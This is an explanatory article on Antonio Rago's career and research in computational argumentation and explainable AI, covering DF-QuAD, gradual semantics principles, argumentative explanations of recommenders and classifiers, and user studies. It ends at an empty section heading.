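# Antonio Rago: career and work on computational argumentation and explainable AI

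## From Formula One strategy to a doctorate on the strength of arguments, 2010 to 2019

Antonio Rago is a Lecturer in Computer Science at King's College London. He works on explainable AI, which develops methods for telling people why an AI system produced a given output. Most of his methods come from computational argumentation, a branch of symbolic AI that formally represents arguments and the relations between them and calculates which arguments to accept, or how strong each one is.

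### From racing to computing

The CV on Rago's Imperial College London page lists a first-class MEng in Automotive Engineering from Loughborough University, which he finished in September 2012 with a thesis on using a reaction wheel to control a motorcycle. By then he had worked for the Mercedes Formula One team, first on a summer placement in 2010 and then as a race strategy placement student until July 2011. He went back in September 2012 as a race strategy engineer and stayed until February 2014. More than a decade later, he returned to race strategy in his research.

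He took his doctorate in Imperial's Department of Computing, supervised by Francesca Toni and Marco Aurisicchio. Toni is Professor in Computational Logic there and leads the Computational Logic and Argumentation group, where Rago stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. Aurisicchio, then in Imperial's Department of Mechanical Engineering, works on how designers record the reasoning behind a design. A third senior collaborator, Pietro Baroni of the University of Brescia in Italy, co-wrote much of the theory.

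### Arguments as a graph

Much of the field builds on a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, which *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) summarises briefly. Dung drew a debate as a directed graph in which each node is an argument and each arrow is an attack, meaning that one argument counts against another. The graph leaves out what the arguments are about. Suppose C attacks B, and B attacks A. We accept C because nothing attacks it. That rules out B, which was the only reason to reject A, so we accept A too. Dung used the term "extension" for a set of arguments that one can accept together. Here, A and C form the grounded extension, the most cautious kind, which starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and adds whatever they defend.

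These graphs have only one relation and return only yes or no. Later authors added support, where one argument counts in favour of another, and replaced yes or no with degrees. Some also gave each argument a starting value, which might reflect the authority of its source or the votes it has received. Baroni, Rago and Toni (2018), in *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?*, brought these variants under one definition, the quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). A QBAF consists of a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation, and a function that assigns each argument a base score, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. A gradual semantics is a rule for calculating each argument's final strength from its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters. In most of what follows, scores and strengths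 run from 0 to 1.

### The ventilation problem

Rago's first published method was a gradual semantics for design decisions. Engineers sometimes lay out a hard decision as an IBIS chart (Issue Based Information System, a format from 1970), with a question at the top, candidate answers below it, and layers of pros and cons below those. In 2015 Baroni, Toni, Aurisicchio and two co-authors added base scores to these charts and called the result a Quantitative Argumentation Debate (QuAD) framework. They also wrote an algorithm to score the answers, and noticed that its scores could change abruptly.

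Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, illustrated the jump with a choice between having a building management system control a dining room's ventilation and letting the users control it. Two arguments support the building system: it saves energy, and elderly occupants need simpler settings. One argument supports user control, which is that users will be more satisfied. With these arguments, QuAD gives the building system a strength of 0.925 and user control 0.950. Then someone objects that negligent users can cause losses, and the strength of user control falls to 0.675.

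Very little of that fall comes from the strength of the objection. User control has a base score of 0.5, a supporting strength of 0.9 and an objection of strength 0.2. Support alone would raise the base score to 0.5 + 0.5·0.9 = 0.95, and attack alone would lower it to 0.5·(1 − 0.2) = 0.4. QuAD returns the average of these two values, here 0.675, unless only one side has any strength, in which case it returns that side's value.

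The jump comes from the change of rule. If the objection had a strength of only 0.0001, the attack value would be almost exactly the base score of 0.5, but QuAD would now average, giving about 0.725. User control therefore loses 0.225 as soon as there is an objection with any strength above zero, and only the remaining 0.05 of the loss depends on how strong the objection is.

### How DF-QuAD works

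Rago and colleagues presented the replacement, DF-QuAD (short for discontinuity-free QuAD), at a knowledge representation conference in Cape Town in April 2016. It has two steps, and *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, a workshop paper by Rago, Čyras and Toni from the same year, gives the formula for each.

The first step combines the strengths on each side. Two attackers with strengths v1 and v2 have a joint strength of

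v1 + v2 − v1·v2

and a third attacker joins that total by the same formula, in any order. Readers may recognise the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. The total grows with every attacker but cannot pass 1. Supporters combine in the same way, and a side with no arguments counts as 0.

The second step compares the sides. Write v0 for the base score, va for the combined attack and vs for the combined support. The final strength is

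v0 − v0·(va − vs) if va ≥ vs

v0 + (1 − v0)·(vs − va) otherwise.

The gap between the two sides determines how far the argument moves from its base score, as a fraction of the distance down to 0 or up to 1. For user control the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the strength is 0.5 + 0.5·0.7 = 0.850. The objection lowers the strength by 0.1 instead of 0.275, and an objection with a strength close to 0 would lower it by almost nothing.

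In a chart with several layers, the calculation starts at the bottom. An extended abstract by Rago and colleagues gives a fuller version of the ventilation chart, with every base score at 0.5. Three arguments attack the claim about elderly occupants: user controls are fairly simple, anyone who struggles will probably have a carer, and the building is aimed at young professionals. Nothing supports or attacks these three arguments, so each stays at 0.5. Their combined strength is 0.875, which reduces the claim about elderly occupants to 0.0625. That claim and the energy argument, which has a strength of 0.5, together give the building system support of about 0.531 and a final strength of about 0.766. User control has one supporter and one attacker of equal strength, so it stays at 0.5. The older QuAD method produces the same two results on this chart. The methods always agree when only one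 side has any strength, and with a base score of 0.5 they also agree when the sides are equal.

In the first example, too, the ranking is the same under both methods. User control at 0.850 is still behind the building system at 0.925, so a weak objection reverses the order either way. But DF-QuAD lets a designer find how strong the objection must be to change the ranking. The options tie when its strength is 0.05, and the designer can ask whether negligence deserves more weight than that. QuAD has no such tipping point, because any objection lowers user control to 0.725 or less. Rago and colleagues called this use of the method reverse engineering and noted that it would be unwelcome wherever participants might manipulate the result. They did not recommend DF-QuAD for everything. QuAD's sharp drop after a first objection seemed disproportionate to them in engineering design, but perhaps not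 in online democratic debate.

DF-QuAD also agrees with Dung when a chart has only attacks and every base score is 1. Arguments in the grounded extension then score 1 and all others score 0. In the chain above, C keeps 1, B drops to 0 and A keeps 1.

### When one argument fills its side

Under the combining formula, a single attacker of strength 1 gives the attacking side a strength of 1, and further attackers cannot add to it. Rago, Čyras and Toni stated this as a property of the method. Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, traced the lack of several desirable guarantees in QuAD and DF-QuAD mainly to this saturation.

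Alfano and colleagues based two objections on it. First, a single full-strength attacker reduces an unsupported argument to 0, whatever its base score. They would prefer a full-strength argument under one such attack to end at 0.5. Second, the two sides cancel out once each contains a full-strength argument, so two full-strength attackers and one full-strength supporter leave the base score unchanged.

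The first objection is weaker than it looks, because Dung's theory also gives 0 to an argument with an undefeated attacker. A semantics that returns 0.5 in that case no longer agrees with Dung's theory. Whether that is a loss depends on whether one reads a strength of 1 as "certainly true" or as "as good as arguments get". The second objection is harder to answer, because the number of arguments on each side stops mattering when the arguments are strongest. In a graph without cycles, though, exact saturation requires at least one base score of exactly 1, which a user can avoid assigning. Near-saturation is more common. Five attackers of strength 0.5 combine to 0.97, and a sixth adds less than 0.02.

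Rival methods have oddities too. Under the Euler-based semantics, an argument with a base score of 0.9 can never fall below 0.81, however many attackers it has. The methods can also give the same claim quite different scores. Alfano and colleagues score a small debate about AI and jobs in which a claim with a base score of 0.5 has an attacker scored 0.9 and two supporters scored 0.1 and 0.2. DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.19, the Euler-based method 0.41, and Potyka's quadratic energy model 0.37.

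### Debates that go in circles

IBIS charts have a bottom layer from which to start calculating strengths, but many debates do not, because two arguments can attack each other or a chain of support can lead back to where it began. Rago, Čyras and Toni extended DF-QuAD to graphs of any shape, with every base score fixed at 0.5. In their version, the strengths are the solution of a set of simultaneous equations. Rago and his co-authors used a standard fixed-point theorem to argue that at least one solution exists. They conjectured that there is only one and left the proof for later.

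The conjecture fails as stated. A counterexample has two camps of two arguments each. The two arguments in a camp support each other, and each argument and its counterpart in the other camp attack each other. Strengths of 0.8 for the first camp and 0.2 for the second satisfy every equation, because 0.5 + 0.5·(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.8 and 0.5 − 0.5·(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.2. But 0.3 and 0.7 also work, as does any other pair that adds up to 1, so the equations alone don't determine which camp is stronger.

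One way to choose a solution is to start from the base scores and apply the formulas repeatedly until the numbers settle. Here, this gives both camps a score of 0.5. On some other graphs, the numbers never settle. Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018), in *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, had split gradual semantics into a step that combines attackers and supporters and a step that adjusts the base score. They proved that the scores settle under every well-behaved semantics of this form when the graph has no cycles. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, fitted DF-QuAD into the same scheme. Without cycles, a single pass through the graph is enough to compute the scores.

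Potyka found that DF-QuAD can fail to converge when a graph contains cycles, even with only two arguments. In his example, the arguments have base scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and each attacks itself and supports the other. Their strengths are 0.18 and 0.82 after one round, 0.96 and 0.04 after two, and 0.06 and 0.94 after three. They continue to swing between the two extremes forever, although a steady solution exists at about 0.64 and 0.36.

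Potyka tried two repairs. One was to damp the second step, so that the gap between the sides changes an argument's strength less. This stops the swinging, but a damped DF-QuAD can no longer take an argument all the way to 0 or 1, however one-sided the evidence. The other was to move the strengths towards their new values in small steps. The strengths then settle on the two-argument graph, and the method is unchanged on graphs without cycles. Potyka had experiments but no proof that the strengths always settle, and he had found no counterexample. For the ordinary version, he could guarantee convergence only when base scores are strictly between 0 and 1 and no argument has more than one attacker or supporter in total.

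The matter is still unresolved. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025), which Rago and Toni co-wrote, gives convergence conditions for a wider family of frameworks and includes DF-QuAD among the semantics it covers. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026) excludes cyclic graphs because final strengths may be undefined there, and describes this as a common assumption in the literature.

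### What a gradual semantics ought to do

By the middle of Rago's doctorate there were many gradual semantics, and their inventors had each listed properties that a sensible one should have. The lists overlapped but used different definitions. For example, one paper on attack-only graphs required that an argument with no attackers keep its base score, and called this maximality, while another on support-only graphs required the same of an argument with no supporters, and called it minimality. Baroni and colleagues collected 29 such properties, sorted them into 11 groups by the idea behind them, and proved that two principles, each with an ordinary and a strict version, imply them all.

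The first principle is balance. An argument's final strength should differ from its base score only if its attackers and supporters are unequal, and any change should favour the stronger side. The 2016 talk on DF-QuAD already contained such cases. The attack and support values below reproduce its published strengths.

| Base score | Attack | Support | QuAD | DF-QuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
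| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.85 |

In the top row, QuAD raises the argument above its base score even though the attacker is stronger than the supporter. In the middle row, it does the same when the two are equally strong. Both results violate balance, and DF-QuAD gives the correct result in both cases.

The other principle, monotonicity, says that if one argument has at least as high a base score as another, at least as strong a set of supporters and no stronger a set of attackers, it must not end up weaker. Suppose a and b both start at 0.5 and are attacked by the same argument, of strength 0.4, but b also has a supporter of strength 0.3. Then b must end up at least as strong as a. DF-QuAD gives 0.3 for a and 0.45 for b. Under the strict version, an argument in a better position must end up strictly stronger. DF-QuAD doesn't satisfy this because of saturation,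 where an argument that already has an attacker of strength 1 is unaffected by further attackers.

Baroni and colleagues wrote the principles to leave some choices open, such as whether an attacker of strength 0 counts as an attacker. Its presence lowers the target's strength under some published methods but has no effect under others. By working through the combinations, they also found many properties that nobody had yet stated, and they wrote out four of them. They then checked the principles against existing semantics from several research groups and found that each semantics satisfied some form of balance and monotonicity. *From fine-grained properties to broad principles for gradual argumentation* (Baroni, Rago and Toni, 2019) is the full journal version.

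This saves considerable work for anyone designing a new semantics, since two proofs can replace dozens, but it does not show which existing semantics is best. Balance counts one set of arguments as stronger than another only if its members can be matched one to one with the other set's and each is at least as strong as its match. In the jobs debate, where the methods gave 0.19, 0.41 and 0.37, one attacker of 0.9 and two weak supporters cannot be matched in either direction, so ordinary balance cannot be used to compare them. Mossakowski and Neuhaus thought it unlikely that everyone would ever agree on one semantics, because some of the disputed properties express philosophical intuitions or depend on the application.

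Rago's doctoral thesis, *Gradual evaluation in argumentation frameworks*, is dated October 2018, and Imperial awarded the degree in January 2019. The thesis groups his work under methods, properties and applications. In 2017 he also published a version of QuAD with votes, for opinion polling, and a study of argument strength based on game theory. The thesis abstract ends with an application that uses the properties of a gradual semantics to extract explanations for the output of recommender systems.

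## Using arguments to explain AI models at Imperial, 2018 to 2023

During his postdoctoral years in Toni's group, Rago held a Doctoral Prize Fellowship at Imperial from the EPSRC, the UK research council for engineering and the physical sciences. His *Events, Awards and Activities* page dates the award to October 2019 and lists a series of explainable AI seminars he organised at Imperial between January 2020 and September 2022. *A Little of That Human Touch*, his 2024 overview of the work described below, lists J.P. Morgan, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the European Research Council as part-funders.

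### Working backwards from a model's numbers

In Rago's doctoral work, the attacks and supports between arguments were given, and the task was to calculate the arguments' strengths. In the explanation work, he and his co-authors start with numbers already in an AI model, such as a predicted film rating or the activation of an artificial neuron. They treat these numbers as the strengths of arguments and look for the attacks and supports that would account for them.

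They call this "forging" an argument graph, and it has three steps. The first is to list the parts of the model that could serve as arguments and the connections between them that could be relations. The second is to choose the conditions that define attack and support, usually by taking a property that a gradual semantics should have and reading it in reverse. Rago calls a set of these conditions an explanation mould. The third is to test each candidate connection against the mould for the input being explained, and keep those that pass. Software can then turn the graph into an explanation for users, such as a table, a paragraph or a conversation. Rago sees an advantage in using the same kind of graph for very different models, because regulators and users would then get explanations in a consistent form.

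*Explaining Causal Models with Argumentation* (Rago, Baroni and Toni, 2022) sets out the method for causal models, in which equations determine some variables from others. Its mould is based on a property called bi-variate reinforcement: strengthening an argument's attacker can only weaken the argument, and strengthening its supporter can only strengthen it. The mould uses this property in reverse, to identify attacks and supports from how variables affect each other. With the rest of the input held fixed, variable X supports variable Y if raising X never lowers Y, lowering X never raises Y, and at least one change to X changes Y. X attacks Y if Y moves in the opposite direction.

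Their example is a group deciding whether to enter a pizzeria. The place seems properly Italian only if the menu spells "margherita" correctly (unlike the drink) and there is no pineapple on the pizzas. The group enters only if it seems Italian. Applying the mould to the four possible inputs gives these roles:

| Spelling correct? | Pineapple? | Seems Italian? | Role of correct spelling | Role of pineapple |
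|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Support | Attack |
| Yes | Yes | No | None | Attack |
| No | No | No | Support | None |
| No | Yes | No | None | None |

In the top row, either a spelling mistake or pineapple would change the verdict, so spelling and pineapple each have an arrow. Pineapple counts as an attacker even though it is absent, because adding it would change the verdict. In the second row, pineapple already determines the verdict, so changing the spelling has no effect and the support arrow disappears.

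Rago and colleagues proved several properties of these graphs. Once the user has chosen which variables to include, each input has exactly one graph. No variable both attacks and supports the same target, and arrows appear only where the causal model has a connection. When every variable has a yes-or-no value, each arrow also identifies a change that would flip its target. A reader can therefore trace the decision to enter back to the spelling or the pineapple without seeing the equations.

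### Recommending films

Rago and Toni first applied the method before it had a name. With Oana Cocarascu, a colleague in Imperial's Department of Computing, they built a film recommender that could explain its recommendations. *Argumentation-Based Recommendations* (Rago, Cocarascu and Toni, 2018) describes the system, which connects each film to its genres, actors and directors, called aspects. It predicts how much a user likes an aspect from ratings of films that have it, then predicts a film's rating from its aspects and from similar users. Ratings run from −1 to 1. An aspect with a positive rating supports the film, one with a negative rating attacks it, and one at 0 "neutralises" it by pulling the average towards the middle.

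Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues (2020), in *Argumentation as a Framework for Interactive Explanations for Recommendations*, simplified this to attack and support. In their example, a user rates *My Fair Lady* 1, *The Birds* 0.4 and *The Umbrellas of Cherbourg* −0.8. Audrey Hepburn is in the first film only, so her predicted rating is 1. Drama applies to all three and gets their average, 0.2. Romance applies only to the third and gets −0.8. *Breakfast at Tiffany's* has Hepburn and both genres, and the genres average −0.3. If actors have a weight of 0.5 and genres 0.8, the film's predicted rating is

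(0.5·1 + 0.8·(−0.3)) / (0.5 + 0.8) = 0.2

which is a mild recommendation. Hepburn and drama support it and romance attacks it.

A user who disagrees can ask for an explanation in one of three formats. The table lists up to three of the strongest supporters with star ratings, here Hepburn with five stars and drama with three. The text version traces one chain of reasons further back, explaining that the system recommended the film because of its actors, specifically Hepburn, whom it infers the user likes because of *My Fair Lady*. The conversational version gives the same content as the text, one question at a time. All three leave out romance, the one argument against the film, because they use only supporters to explain a disputed recommendation.

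The user can then correct the system. If they say they dislike Hepburn and her rating drops to −0.5, the prediction for *Breakfast at Tiffany's* falls to about −0.38, and the predictions for her other films that the user has not rated fall too. Rago and colleagues proved that corrections always move predictions in the expected direction, which they could not guarantee for the 2018 system. The proofs don't establish the further claim in their abstract that recommendations will improve with time. A user who lowers Hepburn's rating because of one bad film may get worse predictions for her others. The improvement over time is a conjecture that the team left for a larger user study.

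The 2020 system was about as accurate as standard methods, but the large lead reported for the 2018 system disappeared in a broader test. In 2018 the system predicted 93% to 95% of ratings to within one star on a set of 528 Netflix films, against 83% to 88% for six standard methods. That test concentrated on people who had rated few films. When the team tested the 2018 system again in 2020, with a different split of the data and over 86,000 held-out ratings, it scored 77% and came last. They attributed the difference to the larger number of test ratings. The 2020 system scored 86% on the Netflix films, against 84% to 88% for the standard methods. It ranked in the middle on one MovieLens dataset, at 84%, and slightly behind the standard methods on another, at 77% against 79% to 82%.

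### Testing the explanations on people

The 2020 paper included a preliminary user study on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The team showed 75 people 70 films each and asked them to rate the ones they had seen. Those who rated enough films received up to three predictions of films they would like and three of films they would not. Anyone who disagreed with a prediction saw two explanations of it in different formats. Of the 51 participants left, 32 compared the table with the text and 19 compared the text with the conversation.

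Before and after the first explanation, participants chose from nine descriptions of how the system worked. Significantly more chose the correct one afterwards (p < .001), with little difference between formats, but they did not feel that they understood the system any better. Trust ratings also rose (p = .017), again with no clear advantage for any format. Participants slightly preferred the table to the text and the text to the conversation, and few had no preference. Some said they liked having everything up front. Even so, 18 of the 19 conversations involved at least two exchanges.

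Rago, Cocarascu, Christos Bechlivanidis, David Lagnado and Toni published a longer article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Rago says its user studies again compared text, tables and conversations for explaining film recommendations, and that understanding and trust improved after explanations in each format. According to the abstract in Imperial College London's *Publications* list, users generally preferred more information but had diverse tastes. Rago takes this as a reason to support many formats, and suspects that preferences may differ even more when more is at stake than the choice of a film.

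Self-reported trust can show that people felt more confident after reading an explanation, but showing that their confidence was justified would require checking whether they then followed good recommendations and rejected bad ones. The 2020 result is hard to interpret because trust rose among people who had just told the system that it had misjudged them. The study also had no comparison group that read something uninformative, so receiving any answer at all could have caused the rise. The question about how the system works is better evidence because it has a right answer, although participants saw the same nine options twice and may have changed their answers anyway.

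### Summing up film reviews

In 2019 Cocarascu, Rago and Toni applied the same approach to reviews, and Rago's *Publications* page lists a 2025 journal version with J. Oksanen as a fourth author. The potential relations come from a hierarchy of parts, in which a film's parts include its acting and script. Language-processing software estimates how positive the reviews are about each part, and these estimates set the base scores in a QBAF. If the film is well reviewed, a well-reviewed part supports it and a poorly reviewed part attacks it.

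When a film has bad reviews, good acting becomes an attack and a bad script becomes a support, so "support" means agreement with the general verdict, not praise. The system can therefore answer questions about badly and well reviewed films in the same way, giving the parts that agree with the verdict as reasons and those that disagree as exceptions.

Rago describes the resulting explanations as faithful to the aggregation, meaning that they match what the system computed. This doesn't guarantee that they summarize the reviews correctly. If the software mistakes sarcasm for praise, the graph will accurately show how the system computed a wrong score.

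### Explaining classifiers

Film ratings suit this treatment because the system's designers chose every connection in it, but classifiers are harder to explain this way. Rago worked on them with Baroni, Toni and Emanuele Albini, who was affiliated with both Brescia and Imperial in 2020. They began with Bayesian network classifiers, which represent variables and the probabilistic dependencies between them, and pick a class by its probability given the input. Their first paper on these, at the IJCAI conference in 2020, proposed counterfactual explanations made of relations between variables, whereas most methods at the time gave each input feature a score. A 2021 paper extended the idea to intermediate variables, so that an explanation could show what happens between input and output. It also let users choose which properties an influence must have to count.

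In 2023, the same four authors published a further paper on the subject in the journal *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*. It set out a requirement they called descriptive accuracy, meaning that the contents of an explanation must correspond to how the system works inside. An explanation that gave a patient's fever as a reason for diagnosing flu would fail if fever lowered the classifier's probability of flu. They defined naive, structural and dialectical versions of the requirement, and tested two popular feature-scoring methods, variants of them and a new method of their own. According to the abstract in Imperial College London's list, the new method satisfies the dialectical version, the most demanding one, "by design", while the others may violate it. The comparison is rather one-sided, since they wrote the test and built a method to pass it. They still needed to show that the test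 matters to people, so they ran a user study, which they report as highlighting its importance.

In 2023, Rago, Fabrizio Russo, Albini, Baroni and Toni published a follow-up to the causal-model paper, with a fairer test of their method. They applied the reinforcement mould to Bayesian and neural-network classifiers and compared it with SHAP, a widely used method that scores each feature's contribution to an output. They found their method better at identifying specific relationships between features and classes, and better on a common metric for counterfactual explanations, though Rago limits the advantage to "certain conditions".

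Both of those comparisons treat the classifier from the outside or through a causal model. Argflow, a 2021 toolkit by Adam Dejl and colleagues including Rago and Toni, instead treats single neurons or groups of neurons inside a neural network as arguments. In one example, a network sorts news texts by topic, and a filter that responds roughly to military terms attacks the label "Business". A user can select the filter and see which words in the text support it. Another project, led by Purin Sukpanichnant, turned whole networks into graphs using an existing technique for tracing outputs back through the layers. The full graphs were too large to present, and the experiments indicated that the quality of the explanation depended heavily on how they were reduced.

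### What the graphs leave out

*Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, sorts explanations into three types. An explanation is intrinsic if the model itself reasons with arguments, complete if an argument graph fully represents another kind of model, and approximate if the graph represents only part of one. By this standard, the review aggregator's explanations were intrinsic and the film recommenders' were approximate.

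Their example of a complete explanation was PageRank, the algorithm that scores web pages by the links they receive. In *PageRank as an Argumentation Semantics* (2020), Albini, Baroni and colleagues first treated each page as an argument and each link as a support. This violated the monotonicity principle from Rago's doctoral work, because PageRank divides a page's score among its outgoing links. A page with ten links gives each target a tenth of what an equally strong page with one link would give, so two targets with apparently equal support can have different strengths. The team then added an argument for every link and made links from the same page attack each other, since they share that page's score. They proved that the pages' strengths in this larger graph equal their PageRank scores. The attacks also show why a page passes on less through each link as it adds more links.

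For most classifiers, an exact translation would be too big to read, and a simpler graph has to omit something. In *On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI* (2022), Potyka, Yin and Toni named the causal-model paper as an example of work that guarantees correctness but not completeness. Every arrow in its graphs stands for a real effect, but some real effects may have no arrow. Correctness alone doesn't make a graph informative, since a graph with no arrows is also correct.

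Their main example is XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Whether raising one input raises or lowers the result depends on the other input, so a graph that includes only effects that hold in all circumstances has no arrows. This example does not transfer directly to the causal-model method, which tests one input at a time. If A is 1 and B is 0, XOR returns 1, and changing either input makes it return 0. The mould therefore makes A a supporter and B an attacker.

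The problem does appear in the bottom row of the pizzeria table. The menu has a spelling mistake and there is pineapple, and either would be enough to put the group off. Correcting only one changes nothing, so neither gets an arrow, and the graph shows no reason for the place seeming inauthentic. The explanation for a bank customer whose application fails on both income and debt would likewise contain neither reason. Rago and colleagues had acknowledged this limit in their paper, writing that the mould was not meant for effects that need several changes at once, and that users who want to know about such effects might need other moulds.

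Features whose effect changes direction across their range cause a second kind of gap. For example, very low and very high blood pressure can both raise a patient's risk. Looking at one patient at a time doesn't solve this, because the reinforcement mould considers every value the feature could take. For a patient with moderately high pressure, a rise would increase the risk, but so would a fall to a dangerously low level. Blood pressure then counts as neither an attacker nor a supporter, however much it contributed to the prediction.

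Potyka and colleagues proposed richer graphs rather than giving up reinforcement. These graphs would have arguments for combinations of features, such as a low income and a university degree, and separate arguments for different ranges of a number. Suitable ranges are easy to find in ensembles of decision trees, which already divide features at fixed points, but hard in a large neural network. The simple graphs are complete for yes-or-no features if each feature pushes a class's probability in the same direction whatever the other features are. The three researchers conjectured that some condition of this kind is also necessary.

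Potyka and colleagues noted in their slides for the workshop talk that each extra argument or joint relation in a graph can make the explanation more complete but harder to follow. The right balance depends on the people reading the explanation, but the causal-model paper had offered only proofs, with user studies among its plans for future work.

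## Dialogue, user studies and language models, 2023 to 2025

Rago set out his own view most fully in *A Little of That Human Touch*, his single-author paper for the early-career track at IJCAI 2024. AI models were becoming harder to interpret as they became more capable. Rago argued that symbolic methods, which represent knowledge explicitly, could help people understand these models and decide whether to trust them. He favoured argumentation partly because it resembles human thinking, and cited a theory that all human reasoning is argumentative.

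That resemblance is a reason to expect argument graphs to suit people, but Rago said that the supposed benefits still needed testing in user studies. He added that argumentative systems were not yet widely used, and that their designers still had to show that the systems could handle large problems and obtain the knowledge they needed. As far as he knew, nobody had represented a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, as an argument graph. He suggested that it might be simpler to leave the language model as it is and add an explainable "argumentative wrapper". In *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2024), Rago, Čyras and colleagues similarly criticised the wider literature for lacking implementations and user studies.

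### Explanation as a two-way argument

Rago saw interaction as an especially good opportunity for argumentation, and he already had a framework for it. Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, treated an explanation as a disagreement that two agents, typically an AI system and a person, try to settle. Each agent has a private QBAF about the same claim. An agent is for the claim if its QBAF gives the claim a strength above 0.5 and against it if the strength is below 0.5. The agents take turns adding attacks and supports to a shared graph. Each copies the other's new arguments into its own QBAF but chooses its own base scores for them. They reveal which side they are on but never their scores. The exchange ends when they agree or have nothing more to add.

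Their worked example shows why the strongest argument can be the wrong one to give. The numbers are theirs, and the film is only an illustration. A system gives a film a strength of 0.336, mainly because of its poor script. The script argument has a base score of 0.8, and a report of clumsy dialogue raises its strength to 0.92. Good acting supports the film with a strength of 0.4. The user likes the film and has two arguments that the system lacks. One, which the user scores at 0.6, is that the script only seems poor because of a bad translation. The other, scored at 0.5, is that the lead actor won an award, which supports the argument about the acting. The table shows the strengths in the system's QBAF after the user's next turn, if the system adopts the user's scores.

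| User's next argument | Poor script | Good acting | Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.336 |
| Bad translation | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.420 |
| Award | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.546 |

The translation argument is stronger, but it only cancels out the report of clumsy dialogue. The award strengthens an argument that had more room to gain, which is enough to change the system's position. An agent with what Rago and his co-authors call greedy behaviour would choose the translation, because it always gives its strongest relevant argument. A counterfactual agent would choose the award, because it estimates how much each argument would change the claim's score. It has to base that estimate on its own scores, so it can be wrong about the other agent.

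The team compared these behaviours in simulations, with 1,000 exchanges per setting. They gave each agent 15 arguments from a random graph of 30, with random base scores and one of four gradual semantics, and kept only pairs that disagreed. In the simplest setting, the system gave up to four arguments directly about the claim and the simulated person said nothing. This settled 13.9% of disagreements. It settled only 8.6% when the person lowered the score of every new argument by 0.2, to imitate confirmation bias. The team kept that bias for the remaining tests, in which the person argued back:

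| System's behaviour | Base score it gives the person's arguments | Disagreements settled | Of those, settled in the system's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 18.8% | 79.3% |
| Greedy | 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% |
| Greedy | 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% |
| Counterfactual | 0.5 | 48.4% | 41.5% |

When both systems were equally open to the person's arguments, the counterfactual system settled more disagreements than the greedy one and won more of them. But a higher settlement rate isn't always better, because the system with the highest rate in the table gave every argument it received the maximum score and usually ended up changing sides. The arguments were also random, so there was no right answer for the agents to reach. The agents never lied, but an agent that picks arguments for their effect can still leave out whatever hurts its case, so its explanations might persuade people without informing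 them. The study had no human participants, so it couldn't test this. Rago's *Publications* page lists a 2025 paper with Avinash Kori and Toni that uses exchanges to explain image classifiers.

### Explaining a cancer risk score

Rago's main user study of this period was about QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and risk factors. In earlier research, British general practitioners who saw its estimates reversed their referral decisions only 3% of the time. A follow-up found that adding a chart of the factors behind each estimate did not increase their trust. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a simpler explanation or a different format would work better.

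They compared SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, with a simpler method called Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1 changes one feature to a healthy baseline, leaves the others unchanged and reports the change in risk. For one fictitious patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing, QCancer estimates a 31.9% risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer. Occlusion-1 attributes 30.8 percentage points of this to the difficulty swallowing, because without it her estimated risk would be about 1.1%.

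The team analysed answers from 94 members of the public and 69 medical students in the UK. Everyone saw SHAP charts for two patients and Occlusion-1 explanations for two others. Half saw Occlusion-1 as charts and half as short sentences. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it. The table shows the estimated advantage of Occlusion-1 over SHAP charts, with statistically significant differences in bold.

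| Group | Occlusion-1 format | Self-rated understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Charts | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Public | Sentences | **0.80** | **0.46** |
| Students | Charts | 0.51 | **0.57** |
| Students | Sentences | **0.67** | 0.23 |

Both groups felt they understood the sentences better than the SHAP charts, but their ratings of the SHAP and Occlusion-1 charts did not reliably differ. This suggests that the format mattered more than the method, but the study can't confirm it because the team found no natural way to put SHAP into sentences and left that combination out. The trust ratings were less consistent. The public trusted the sentences more than the SHAP charts, while the students trusted the Occlusion-1 charts more.

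Participants also had to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions. Neither method did significantly better than the other on this test, and only the students' answers about Occlusion-1 were reliably better than chance. One wrong option described each percentage as the feature's share of the predicted risk. Occlusion-1 scores cannot be shares, since the patient's five largest add up to more than 110 points and her total risk is 31.9%. The sum exceeds the risk because the factors increase each other's effect, and the method counts the joint effect under each of them.

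In the 2020 film study, people's answers improved after an explanation, although they didn't feel they understood the system better. In this study, people felt they understood one explanation better but did no better on the test. Self-ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a test. The study also doesn't show whether argumentative explanations help patients or doctors, because SHAP and Occlusion-1 only score features rather than build argument graphs.

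### A wrapper for language models

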